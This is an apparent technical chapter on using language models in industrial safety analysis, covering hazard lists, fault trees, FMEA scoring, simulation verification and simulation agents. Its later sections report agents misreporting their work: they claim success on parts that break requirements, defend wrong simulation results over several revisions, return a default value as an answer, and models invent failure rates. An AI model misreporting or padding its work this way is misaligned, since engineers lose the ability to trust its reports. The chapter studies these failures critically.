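A hazard analysis tool can itself contribute to an accident, for example by citing a standard that does not exist. Tetteh and colleagues therefore applied STPA to such tools. The controllers in their analysis include the language model, the programs that check its output, the component that compares several models, and the engineer on call. The hazards they found include unlogged model calls, unnoticed changes to the model version, reports sent out with unresolved errors, and system descriptions tampered with to steer the analysis.

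The researchers used these hazards to derive eight rules for running the tool, such as recording the exact model version. Another 21 rules govern the analysis, such as not inventing standards. The researchers then had models analyse the tool's own description and searched the results for themes that match the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all 8 rules for running the tool and 18 of the other 21. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together covered 3 of the 8 and 12 of the 21. The prompts contained the rules, so the result does not prove that the stronger pair would have derived them unaided, but it suggests that a weaker model can miss hazards even when it is given the relevant rules.

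In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether the rules change what a model writes, using 20 requests they wrote to provoke bad behaviour, such as leaving out a type of unsafe action or sounding too certain. With the 21 rules in the prompt, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general list of principles about being helpful, honest and harmless made almost no difference. Specific instructions therefore seem worth writing, although the same team wrote the rules and the scoring scheme.

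The agreement figures depend heavily on how the program matches entries. In five runs in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini analysed the tool, 22% of the unsafe control actions matched when the program compared words, and 75% matched when it used a separate language program to compare meaning. For hazards, the figures were 20% and 71%. An earlier version compared identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. The 75% is for two models from one company. Agreement across the five models in the table above could not be nearly as high, because the study's formula divides the number of matches by the length of the longer list. Even if all 45 of GPT-4o's entries matched entries among Claude Sonnet 4's 183, the rate would be only 25%.

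The themes are also hard to count. The main method was a keyword search, and GPT-4o was a second judge. The two agreed only moderately over 270 judgements, with a kappa of 0.39, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. No safety engineer scored the same analyses, so it is unclear which method was more accurate.

An engineer who compares two prompts on one run each could easily draw the wrong conclusion. In an exploratory run with random variation in the output, the models covered all eight rules for running the tool only when the prompt contained the full set of rules, which suggested that adding rules helped them find more hazards. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with the random settings fixed, and the pair covered six of the eight with no rules in the prompt and three with the full set. Over three repeats, the averages were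 4.7 and 3.0. The researchers attribute most of the variation between the rule sets to noise.

When the researchers repeated the tests on the braking, pump and landing systems, the number of slots varied by 12% or less in 11 of 12 combinations of model and system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same number every time. A stable result can still be incomplete, partly because the description limits what a model can find. A 66-word description of the tool left out the part that compares models, and the analysis included none of that part's hazards.

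### The vessel's hazard list and the errors that recur

Suppose the engineers give a current model the vessel's diagram and recipe and ask for causes of "more pressure". A good answer might contain these:

- The feed runs too fast for the cooling to keep up.
- The cooling water fails.
- The stirrer stops, unreacted liquid collects, and it reacts all at once when the stirrer restarts.
- The vent line blocks.
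- The operator adds the wrong liquid or the wrong amount.
- A fire outside heats the vessel.

All of these are credible and would apply to almost any vessel of this type. But last year, fitters at this site moved the feed line to get round a new beam, which left a low point where cleaning fluid collects. At the next start-up, the fluid enters the vessel first and speeds up the reaction. A piping and instrumentation diagram shows how parts connect but not how high they are, so the model could not identify the low point. The operators know that the first batch after cleaning runs hot. A model might well list "contamination", but that is too general to prompt anyone to drain the line.

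This loss of specific context is the error that matters most for a safety case. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the engineers described a car that produces unwanted drive force on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. It described the same malfunction and collision but left out the slope and the distance, which determine whether the driver can stop in time. The paper's summary of the scenario gives the distance but not the slope, so the model ignored the distance and may never have received the slope. Better prompts can help with details that are in the input, but someone who knows the site has to supply the rest.

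Models also add hazards that don't belong to the system, as with the satellite in the brake analysis. Reviewers have to check that each entry applies to the system being analysed, not just that it sounds sensible.

A language model's risk ratings are less reliable than the hazards it identifies. Siddique describes a study by Collier and colleagues in which models imagined hazards adequately but struggled with numerical risk assessment. Their ratings can be too high as well as too low. Wu and colleagues give a case in which a model treated a pedestrian or cyclist 33 metres ahead as almost impossible to avoid, although the car was already slowing down, and so raised the level from B to D. A team therefore can't correct the ratings by moving them all up a level, and should rate the vessel's hazards itself.

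Suggested safeguards are also biased toward procedural measures, which depend on people doing the right thing. Most of the safeguards in Lee and colleagues' worksheets were of this kind. For the vessel, a model with this bias would more often suggest training the operators to watch the pressure than fitting a relief valve. If the engineers copy such suggestions into the safety requirements, the safety case relies on the operators' attention where the plant could have had a physical barrier.

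## Building fault trees and failure tables, and computing the risk

Once engineers have a list of hazards, they have to work out which combinations of failures lead to each one, and then how likely those combinations are. Finding the combinations requires knowledge of the plant, and engineers still do most of this work themselves, although language models can now draft fault trees and FMEA tables. Calculating the likelihoods is arithmetic, which programs have done reliably for decades.

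### Cut sets and the arithmetic

A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event at the top of a fault tree. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. For the reaction vessel, the top event is that both protection channels fail when the pressure rises. A channel fails if its sensor or its valve fails, so the tree has four minimal cut sets: both sensors, both valves, and the two pairs that combine one channel's sensor with the other channel's valve.

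A program finds the minimal cut sets by working down from the top of the tree and replacing each gate with its inputs. It keeps the inputs of an "and" gate together in one combination and starts a separate combination for each input of an "or" gate. It then deletes every combination that contains a smaller one. Any two correct programs return the same sets for the same tree.

Suppose the vessel has less reliable parts than in the first example, so that each sensor fails on demand with probability 0.01 and each valve with probability 0.02. If all four parts fail independently, the program multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds the results.

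| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sensor 1 and sensor 2 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| Sensor 1 and valve 2 | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 |
| Valve 1 and sensor 2 | 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 |
| Valve 1 and valve 2 | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
| Total | 0.0009 |

The total is slightly too high because it counts some cases twice, such as those in which all four parts fail. The difference is small for rare failures, and many programs use this approximation. Others compute the exact value, here 0.000888, with a binary decision diagram, which splits the calculation, one failure at a time, into the case where that failure happens and the case where it does not. For very large trees, programs often drop cut sets below a chosen probability, so the analyst should check that lowering this limit gives nearly the same total.

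The computed risk also depends on giving a shared part the same name throughout the tree. Suppose both channels draw power from one supply, which fails on one demand in 1,000. If the supply has the same name in both branches, the program counts it as a cut set on its own, and the total rises to about 0.0019. If one branch calls it "24 V supply" and the other "power unit", the program treats them as two independent parts and returns about 0.00096, half the true figure. Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026) list inconsistent names for identical components among the problems that arise when a language model writes a fault tree directly from a system description (*Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*).

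### A shared cause missing from the tree

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several components at once, such as the sticky deposit that jams both of the vessel's valves. A simple way to include such events is to assume that a fixed share of each channel's failures also disables the other channel. Engineers call this share the beta factor.

Each channel fails with a probability of about 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. If 10% of these failures have a shared cause, the probability splits into 0.027 for failures of one channel alone and 0.003 for failures of both together. The protection then fails with probability 0.027² + 0.003, or about 0.0037, compared with 0.0009 without the shared cause. With one demand a year, the shared cause raises the frequency of overpressure from about once in 1,100 years to about once in 270.

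The omission also changes the protection's apparent rating under IEC 61508, which sets four safety integrity levels (SIL) for how reliably a safety function must work. For a function that acts only rarely, SIL 2 covers average probabilities of failure on demand from 0.001 up to 0.01, and SIL 3 covers 0.0001 up to 0.001. Leaving out one branch makes the risk look a quarter as large and makes the vessel's protection appear to fall in the SIL 3 range instead of the SIL 2 range. A project must also meet design and development requirements before it can claim a level.

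As in the first example, checking the arithmetic would not reveal this, because every check would use the same four cut sets. The missing fifth cut set is a single event, and to find it someone has to ask what could disable both channels at once, perhaps after seeing the residue the liquid leaves in the valves.

Including the shared-cause branch matters more here than the size of the beta factor. With these figures, the protection leaves the SIL 3 range once about one in 280 channel failures has a shared cause. Leaving the branch out can also lead to a poor design decision. Without it, adding a third identical channel would cut the calculated probability of failure to 0.03³, or 0.000027. But if the same deposit can jam all three valves, the real probability is still about 0.003, and the plant has paid for a channel that adds very little. Using a different type of valve in one channel might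 reduce the risk more.

### Fault trees generated from a design model

In model-based safety analysis, engineers describe how each component can fail and a program assembles the fault tree. HiP-HOPS, a method developed by Yiannis Papadopoulos and colleagues, starts from a design model of components and connections. The engineers annotate each component with the faults that can appear at its outputs and the internal failures or faulty inputs that can cause them. For one of the vessel's channels, the annotations might be:

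- Valve: the feed continues if the valve sticks open or no close command arrives.
- Program: no close command leaves the program if it has a fault or the pressure reading is too low.
- Sensor: the reading is too low if the sensor sticks.

The program starts at "the feed continues" and follows the connections backwards, joining the annotations into a tree. It can also produce an FMEA table from the same annotations. AltaRica, a modelling language from French research in the 1990s, describes each component by its states, the events that change them, and how its state affects what flows through it. Tools can compile such a model into a fault tree. They can also explore sequences of events, which matters when the order of failures changes the outcome, as with a backup pump that starts only after the main pump stops.

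If the designers add a valve, the engineers update the model and run the analysis again. This prevents a common error in manual work, where nobody updates the fault tree after a design change. The program also won't skip a connection because of fatigue, as a person might.

The errors that remain come mostly from the model. The generated tree will not contain the sticky deposit unless someone has entered it, because the deposit does not travel along any connection between the two valves. The same is true of fire, vibration and a fitter who adjusts both sensors wrongly. The model may also differ from the plant. If the drawing shows two separate pressure tappings but the fitters connected both sensors to one, a blockage in that tapping disables both channels, though the tree treats them as independent.

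*Concept-Guided LLM Agents for Human-AI Safety Codesign* (2024) combines this approach with a language model. A program turns a system model into a list of components and connections, with "and", "or" or "N out of M" failure logic attached to each component, and a language-model agent works from that list. The agent at least starts from the designers' account of how the parts connect, but somebody still has to make sure that account is complete.

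### Language models that draft fault trees

A general chatbot may produce a fault tree that looks right but has the wrong logic. Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2024), in *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase*, asked three services for a fault tree of a lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use to measure distances. Gemini returned general theory, and ChatGPT produced an unreadable picture. Perplexity did better, particularly when it wrote code for a drawing program instead of drawing the tree directly.

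Perplexity's first coded tree had 17 causes, all joined by "or", so any one of them could make the lidar fail. The researchers then asked for proper gates and pasted in seven error messages from the drawing program, one after another, until the code ran. The final tree had six causes, and two of its three groups had changed from "or" to "and". In this tree, a degraded laser disables the lidar only if the power supply also has a problem, and bad weather matters only if there is also direct sunlight glare.

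If the laser and the power supply each fail with probability 0.01, the "or" gate gives about 0.02 and the "and" gate gives 0.0001, which is 200 times smaller. Shetiya and colleagues conclude that the model understands the use of the gates, but they do not comment on this change or score the trees against an expert's. The journal version, *Fault Tree Analysis Generation Using Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more cautious and states that the work does not solve the whole problem. An engineer who asks a model to fix the format of a generated diagram should compare the gates before and after, since the request can change the logic.

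A test from May 2026, with much tighter control, had a far better result. In *Automated Fault Tree Generation with a Constraint Driven Large Language Model*, Kim and Kim (2026) used a custom version of ChatGPT to build a fault tree for the auxiliary feedwater system of a Korean nuclear plant (their report does not name the underlying model). In all twenty independent sessions, the generated tree had the same top event probability as the experts' tree, 1.450 × 10⁻⁵, and the same number of minimal cut sets, 6,184. Kim and Kim also report consistent results for several other systems.

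However, the model received a great deal of help. It was given the plant diagram, a written description, a list of failure modes, the probability of each basic failure, and the groups of components that can fail from a common cause. It also had fixed rules for turning components in series into "or" gates and parallel ones into "and" gates. Kim and Kim point out that it still had to identify the relevant components from the diagram and text and work out how their failures combine. The result is good evidence that a constrained model can assemble a large tree, but it doesn't show that the model would have noticed a missing failure mode or shared cause, because the experts had already supplied both. In the vessel example, this would be equivalent to giving the model the 10% and asking it to draw the tree. The claim of "expert-level accuracy" in a companion abstract, *Fault Tree Automation Through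 a Constraint-Driven Large Language Model*, is therefore too broad.

Two fault trees can have equal totals but different logic. A stricter test compares their cut sets one by one, and Kim and colleagues, mainly at Idaho National Laboratory, propose this for their own system. In that system, a language model fills in a structured record of functions, configurations, systems, components and failure modes, choosing the failure modes from a fixed list. An analyst reviews the record, and predefined rules turn it into a tree. The test then calculates the precision and recall of the tree's cut sets against those of an expert's tree. When a cut set has no exact match, the test finds the closest one so that an analyst can see which failure differs. Kim and colleagues have not yet applied the method to their planned nuclear case studies.

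Comparing cut sets avoids penalising a tree for a different layout, but simply counting matches can mislead. If an expert's tree for the vessel has five cut sets and the generated tree omits only the one for the shared cause, precision is 100% and recall is 80%, even though the missing set accounts for about 80% of the risk. Anyone using this measure should also report what share of the total probability the matched sets cover.

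The expert's tree is not a perfect reference either. Siddique argues that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, since they break it down differently and have different experience. Some of these differences disappear once a program reduces the trees to cut sets. Others are disagreements about what can fail, so a generated tree that differs from the expert's could be the correct one.

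Shentu and Trapp (2026), in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, prefer to leave the analyst in charge. Their co-pilot suggests further causes for an existing fault tree, and they apply it to a system that keeps a car in its lane. For the vessel, it might suggest "deposit in both valves" to engineers who have drawn only the four cut sets. The tree may still be incomplete when the co-pilot has no more suggestions.

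Models can also struggle to use a fault tree that someone else has built. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models complete fault trees as text, with 140 nodes on average, and had them track down faults by questioning a simulated user who gave vague answers and corrected an earlier observation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, identified exactly the right faults in 53.76% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 41.40%. This repair task differs from calculating risk, but a program that computes cut sets is still the better choice for finding which failures combine to cause the top event.

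### Failure tables and their scores

An FMEA table often ranks failures as well as listing them. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes a procedure in which the team scores each failure for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to notice), often from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number, which helps them decide what to fix first.

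Small differences in the scores have a large effect on their product. If a team gives the vessel's stuck sensor 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 6 for detection, the product is 162. Lowering each score by one point gives 8 × 2 × 5 = 80. The table also treats failures one at a time, so it can list two stuck valves without showing that one deposit can cause both failures.

*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on diagrams of automotive systems. The models extracted the components and signals from each diagram and filled in the FMEA. Compared with tables validated by an expert, they were 92% accurate in extracting signals and classifying components, and 70% to 90% accurate in the three scores. If errors in the scores are independent, all three are right in only 34% to 73% of rows.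 The models were also sensitive to poor diagrams and could not reliably propose new ways to detect a failure.

Agreement with an expert's score is a limited test, because the expert's 3 for occurrence is itself a judgement. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, credits machine learning with making the scores less subjective, but lists inconsistent scoring among the main limitations of language models. This may be because a program trained on maintenance records can estimate how often a part has failed, while a chatbot given only a diagram has no such records.

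Better source documents improve the rows of a failure table more than the scores. *A Retrieval Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis* describes a tool that extracts the dependencies between software modules from 128 specifications of AUTOSAR, a standard software architecture for cars. The tool drafts tables for FMEA, fault trees and dependent failure analysis, which is the search for causes that several parts share, and an expert then reviews the drafts. Specifications can show that two functions rely on the same module, which is what a common-cause search needs, but they don't show how often the module fails.

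A language model can extract failure modes from thousands of customer complaints and repair reports, and each row of the failure table can cite its source report. But complaints come only from people whose part broke, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many parts were in use and how long they ran.

### Tracing each number to a source

A language model asked for a failure rate will usually supply one, even if it has no data. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems engineering documents from three language models with expert-written ones. A close reading of the best model-written set found three typical faults: fixing requirements too early, specifying too much, and giving "unsubstantiated estimates". An invented failure rate is hard to spot because real rates for valves vary widely with the type of valve, the liquid and the maintenance. Almost any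 value between 0.001 and 0.05 would look reasonable for the vessel.

The safest arrangement is to keep the language model away from the numbers. It can draft the tree and name the failures, while the probabilities come from a separate data file that an engineer maintains. A script can stop the calculation if a failure has no entry in the file, which is better than a plausible guess. Each entry should record:

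- the value and its unit, such as per demand or per year
- the source, with its edition and page, or the plant's own test log
- the equipment and conditions that the data describe
- any conversion between the source and the tree
- the range of uncertainty.

For example, suppose the site's log shows 6 stuck valves in 150 yearly tests, or 0.04 failures per valve per year. A valve that sticks between tests goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so it is out of action for about 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 of the time, the figure in the tree. The result will be double the correct value if a model copies 0.04 from the log into a column of probabilities per demand, and half the correct value if the plant moves to a test every two years and nobody updates the tree. When both channels are tested on the same day, the engineer also has to allow for both being most likely to be stuck just before the next test.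 Because the estimate is based on only six failures, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.007 and 0.04.

A citation from the model is only a starting point. The engineer still has to open the document, find the value, and check that it describes a similar valve in similar service, because data from valves in clean water are a poor guide to valves handling a liquid that leaves deposits.

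The beta factor needs the same treatment, although plants rarely have enough shared failures to measure it. Part 6 of IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating it, with questions about how well the designers have separated the channels, whether the parts differ in type, and whether the same people maintain both channels. The engineers should keep their answers with the number, because someone who knows the valves can dispute an answer such as "the process liquid leaves no deposits" more easily than a figure of 2% on its own.

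## Running engineering calculations and simulations

Two results in the reaction vessel's safety case come from simulations. One is the highest pressure after a valve closes, which supports sub-claim 2. The other is the stress in the steel wall, which determines how much pressure the vessel can hold. Language models can now write a simulator's input files, run it and report the result, so an engineer may receive the result without seeing any of the choices behind it.

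### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks whether those equations suit the intended use, mainly by comparing results with measurements. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the answer could be, given whatever isn't known exactly, such as the true thickness of a wall.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for this work, including V&V 10 for solid mechanics, V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer, and V&V 40 for medical devices. Under V&V 40, the amount of checking depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The tool standards assign their grades in a similar way.

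Engineers first verify the code by running it on problems with a known exact answer and checking that the error shrinks at the expected rate as the mesh gets finer. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system of language-model agents for finite element simulation, reports such a test on three problems, in which the error fell with the square of the element size. This is good evidence about the solver, but it doesn't show how large the error is in any particular job. To estimate that error, engineers repeat the job on finer meshes.

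### Three meshes for one stress

Suppose the engineers want the peak stress where a pipe joins the vessel wall. A finite element program divides the steel into small blocks, called elements, which together form a mesh. It approximates the deformation inside each element with a simple formula. Smaller elements give a more accurate stress but take longer to compute. The engineers apply the same pressure to three meshes and get these (invented) results:

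| Mesh | Element size | Peak stress |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 8 mm | 152 MPa |
| Medium | 4 mm | 173 MPa |
| Fine | 2 mm | 179 MPa |

The stress rises by 21 MPa at the first refinement and by 6 MPa at the second, so the change shrinks by a factor of 21 ÷ 6 = 3.5. The error falls in proportion to the element size raised to the power p, the observed order of convergence. Halving the element size divides the error by 2^p, so 2^p = 3.5 and p = log 3.5 ÷ log 2 = 1.8. The theoretical order for this element type is 2. An observed order close to the theoretical one suggests that the meshes are fine enough for the next step.

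If the changes keep shrinking at the same rate, further refinement will add a total of 6 ÷ (3.5 − 1) = 2.4 MPa, so the extrapolated stress for infinitely small elements is 181.4 MPa. V&V 20 uses the grid convergence index for the error band, which multiplies the 2.4 MPa by a safety factor of 1.25 when there are three meshes. The result is 179 ± 3 MPa.

If the design rules allow 180 MPa at this point, the fine-mesh result passes, but its error band crosses the limit. The coarse mesh alone would have shown a comfortable margin of 28 MPa.

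At a perfectly sharp inside corner, the equations give an infinite stress, so the calculated stress keeps rising with each mesh refinement, for example from 152 to 173 to 197 MPa. Engineers cannot put an error band on a value that does not converge, so they have to model the rounded weld that the real vessel has.

The 3 MPa band covers only the mesh. If the wall is nominally 12 mm thick but could be half a millimetre thinner, the stress could be about 4%, or 7 MPa, higher. The engineers also need a measurement to compare with the simulation. Suppose gauges on the wall show 188 MPa during a pressure test, 9 MPa more than the simulation. V&V 20 combines the standard uncertainties of the mesh, the inputs and the measurement, here 1.5, 4 and 3 MPa, as √(1.5² + 4² + 3²) = 5.2 MPa. Doubling this for roughly 95% confidence gives 10 MPa. The simulation's own error could therefore make its stress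 between 1 MPa too high and 19 MPa too low. The test does not prove the equations wrong, but the true stress could be as high as 198 MPa.

### Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a North Sea gas platform designed to stand on a concrete base with 24 cells and four shafts. In August 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord during a trial when a wall broke and the base sank. The wall was part of a tricell, a triangular space where three cells meet.

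The investigation report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which the University of Cagliari excerpts, traced the failure to an inaccurate finite element analysis. Shear is the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next, and the analysis underestimated the shear stresses by 47%, so the true stresses were almost twice the calculated ones. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, and it had failed at 65.

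Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* reports that the original model had 23,000 elements, but its mesh was too coarse in the tricells. The inquiry by Statoil, the platform's operator, also found badly detailed reinforcement and no separate design for the tricell joint. These errors were connected. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall had no stirrups, the steel ties that resist shear, because the analysis had shown so little shear. Continuing the stirrups higher up the wall, or making some other bars half a metre longer, would have let the wall resist about 20 more metres of water. The builder's investigation reached the same main conclusion, and tests on eight full-scale sections confirmed it, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

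This was a failure of verification, because the physics was ordinary but the program had not solved it accurately where it mattered. A finer mesh or a hand calculation would have exposed the error. Water pushes evenly on such a wall, so each end has to carry half the total load, whatever the mesh. An exercise from NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, lists hand calculation as one way to obtain forces that balance the load. Ivar (1997), writing for SINTEF, also wanted commercial programs to warn users automatically when such errors are likely.

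### The Crater tool and Columbia

Crater was a formula, based on impact tests, for estimating how deeply debris would penetrate the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch, and engineers at the contractor Boeing ran Crater while the crew was in orbit.

Boeing's engineers knew they were using Crater far outside its data. Today reports that their slides described the flight condition as "significantly outside the test database". The foam had an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the test pieces. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*, the engineers discounted this because the program was "designed to be conservative" and had overpredicted penetration in tests. They reasoned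 that soft foam would do little harm to the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon, and judged that the expected damage was not an issue.

Columbia broke up during re-entry, and all seven crew members died. The official report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), concluded that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge. One of the findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now is that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for judging damage from debris.

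The Crater case shows why a formula must be validated for the conditions in which it is used. The engineers had seen Crater overpredict damage from small pieces, and they applied the same correction to a piece 640 times as large, although nobody had measured the formula's error at that size. A finer calculation would not have helped. Outside its test data, Crater could not show whether the shuttle was safe or doomed. Its warning was about the tiles, and the fatal damage was elsewhere. The engineers needed other evidence, such as photographs of the wing, and an alarming result was a good reason to insist on getting it.

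### Runs that finish and runs that are right

Simulation agents are language models that can run programs, read the output and try again. Most tests of them come from 2025 or later, and the agents' scores depend heavily on the definition of success.

*Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on setting up 110 flow problems in OpenFOAM, a free simulator. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 88.2%, where success meant that the simulation ran. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, also compared the results with reference solutions. Foam-Agent with the same model completed 92 of 110 cases (83.6%), but only 37 (33.6%) were also accurate, so 55 of the completed runs were wrong.

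Results that count as accurate can still have sizeable errors. The score is the squared error divided by the squared reference value, and a result passes at 10% or less. A flow that is 30% too slow everywhere scores 0.3² = 9% and passes. A result that is 47% too low everywhere, like the calculated shear in Sleipner's walls, would score 22% and earn half marks, but not count as a success.

*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used 15 problems for COMSOL, a commercial simulator, each with one number to compute. The best agent, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote code in which 88% of the lines ran, but only one of its answers came within 10% of the correct value. In that case, the agent returned 20 °C and the correct answer was 18.3 °C. Since 20 °C is COMSOL's default temperature, the agent had probably not solved that problem either.

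Newer models do far better on familiar problems. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and two other models with ordinary coding tools. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 96.4% of the 110 OpenFOAM cases, judged against reference solutions. Shi and Zhang compare this with Foam-Agent's 88.2%, but that figure counts all runs that finished, whether or not they matched the reference solutions. Foam-Agent's 33.6% is a fairer comparison. It makes the improvement much larger than Shi and Zhang claim, though part of it may come from different test conditions.

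The model's 96.4% success rate also depended on reading the relevant OpenFOAM tutorial first. The benchmark's cases are variations on those tutorials. Without the tutorials, the model solved 80.9%. An engineer with an unusual vessel may not have a tutorial close to their case. On FEABench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each solved 5 of the 15 problems. All of these figures come from single runs.

Design is harder to score because many different designs can be right, so *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated each design to check whether it met its requirements. Its benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields, from control systems to structures. The best model, o3, passed 34.4%, and every model failed every analog circuit task. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 reached nearly 60% after ten rounds of feedback from the evaluation. Missing engineering knowledge and violated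 constraints made up more than half of the errors in the three models the researchers examined, while arithmetic errors were rare.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam-Agent 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 110 | The simulation runs | 88.2% |
| CFDLLMBench, Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 110 | It runs and matches the reference | 33.6% |
| The same type of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 with tutorials | 110 | It runs and matches the reference | 96.4% |
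| FEABench, Gemini 1.5 Pro agent | 15 | The number is within 10% | 1 of 15 |
| FEABench, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5 | 15 | The number is within 10% | 5 of 15 |
| EngDesign, o3 | 101 | The design meets every requirement | 34.4% |

An agent's report of success is weak evidence that its work is correct. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues and Rodrigues (2026) had four models build mechanical parts in design software. When limited to a single attempt, the models reported completion 98% of the time. In 14.1% of attempts, the part looked valid but broke at least one requirement, such as a dimension. This fell to 3.2% when the models had to measure the part before reporting success. A similar rule would suit a simulation agent, which could be required to print the mass balance before it reports a pressure.

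### Finding the error in a plausible run

A wrong simulation can produce a smooth, believable picture. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no background in fluid flow used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate a furnace in which methane reacts to form graphene. In one version, an equation ignored how the gas thins out as it heats, so methane vanished from the calculation. The methane fell by about 73% along the tube, as it might if the reaction were using it up. In another case, an assistant used sophisticated physical arguments to defend wrong results through three revisions of the simulation. An inlet speed of 14.6 metres per second, instead of 3.45, went uncorrected for 13 further prompts.

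This is one case study, but the remedy is sensible. The researchers built the model in six stages and set a numerical test for each one beforehand, such as checking that the methane stays the same everywhere when there is no reaction. They did not accept the assistants' explanations as evidence. Explicit instructions drawn from the literature cut the number of prompts in the last stage by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude, but both kinds of error still occurred.

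A simulation can obey every law of physics and still model the wrong experiment, so checking the physics is not enough. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, found such runs in their work on underground carbon dioxide storage, so they separately compare the inputs and results with the user's request. In one early failure, a language model rewrote the whole input file, which removed a warning but also deleted the event that drove the calculation. The simulator then exited without computing any time steps.

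One system uses ordinary code for as much of the simulation setup as possible. In 80 attempts on two flow problems, documentation and examples raised the number of structurally valid input files from 5 out of 20 to all 20. But all 20 simulations were acceptable only when fixed rules prepared the complete input.

A second model can help check results, but it can miss faults too. In *AI CFD Scientist* (2026), a model that inspects images of the results caught 14 of 16 planted faults. It caught only 2 of the 4 runs that had stopped before the solution settled, because a shortened run can look complete. A script that tracks how much the solution is still changing would be a better check for this fault.

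For the vessel's pressure simulation, the engineers could combine these checks as follows:

| Check | Example of an error it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare each input with the request | The valve closes in 2 seconds instead of 5 |
| Balance the mass and energy | Gas disappears during the run |
| Switch off the reaction and the heating | The pressure still rises |
| Halve the time step | The peak pressure changes by 10% |
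| Estimate the peak by hand | A unit error makes it ten times too low |

None of them would show that the reaction data are wrong for this recipe. Finding that out takes a measurement, usually in a small laboratory vessel, and then a judgement about whether the result also applies to the large vessel.

### Surrogates that replace the solver

A learned surrogate is a program trained on the results of many solver runs. It predicts the result for new inputs without solving the equations. If one simulation of the vessel takes an hour, 10,000 runs with varied inputs take more than a year on one computer. A surrogate trained on 500 runs might predict all 10,000 results in minutes, which makes a thorough uncertainty analysis practical.

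Published claims about speed may be overstated. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had compared it with a weak baseline. A baseline is weak if, for example, the conventional solver is inefficient, or is slowed by running at a much higher accuracy than the surrogate reaches. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers often don't publish negative results.

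The criticism has had some effect. In a 2025 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Johannes Brandstetter agreed that fair comparison is a problem and called for stronger benchmark problems. Weather forecasting shows that a learned model can beat a strong baseline. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its physics-based model since 2025 and reports better scores on many measures. But forecasters have decades of data and can check every forecast against the weather a few days later. The vessel's engineers can't routinely check their surrogate this way, because it predicts an event they hope will never happen. They should ask a vendor how long a good conventional solver takes to reach the same accuracy. They should also ask how large the surrogate's error is at the highest pressures, since a low average error can hide a large one there.

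As with Crater, the surrogate's accuracy is known only for conditions similar to those in its training data, but a hazard analysis is mostly about abnormal conditions. If all 500 training runs had cooling at 50% to 100% of full flow, the surrogate will still return a pressure for no cooling, and the figure may look reasonable.

A range check on each input catches that case, but not an unusual combination of inputs. Suppose the training runs cover feed temperatures from 10 to 40 °C, and hot feeds always had strong cooling. A feed at 38 °C with cooling at 55% is inside both ranges but far from every training run. A program can detect this by measuring the distance from the new case to the nearest training runs, after scaling each input so that degrees and percentages are comparable.

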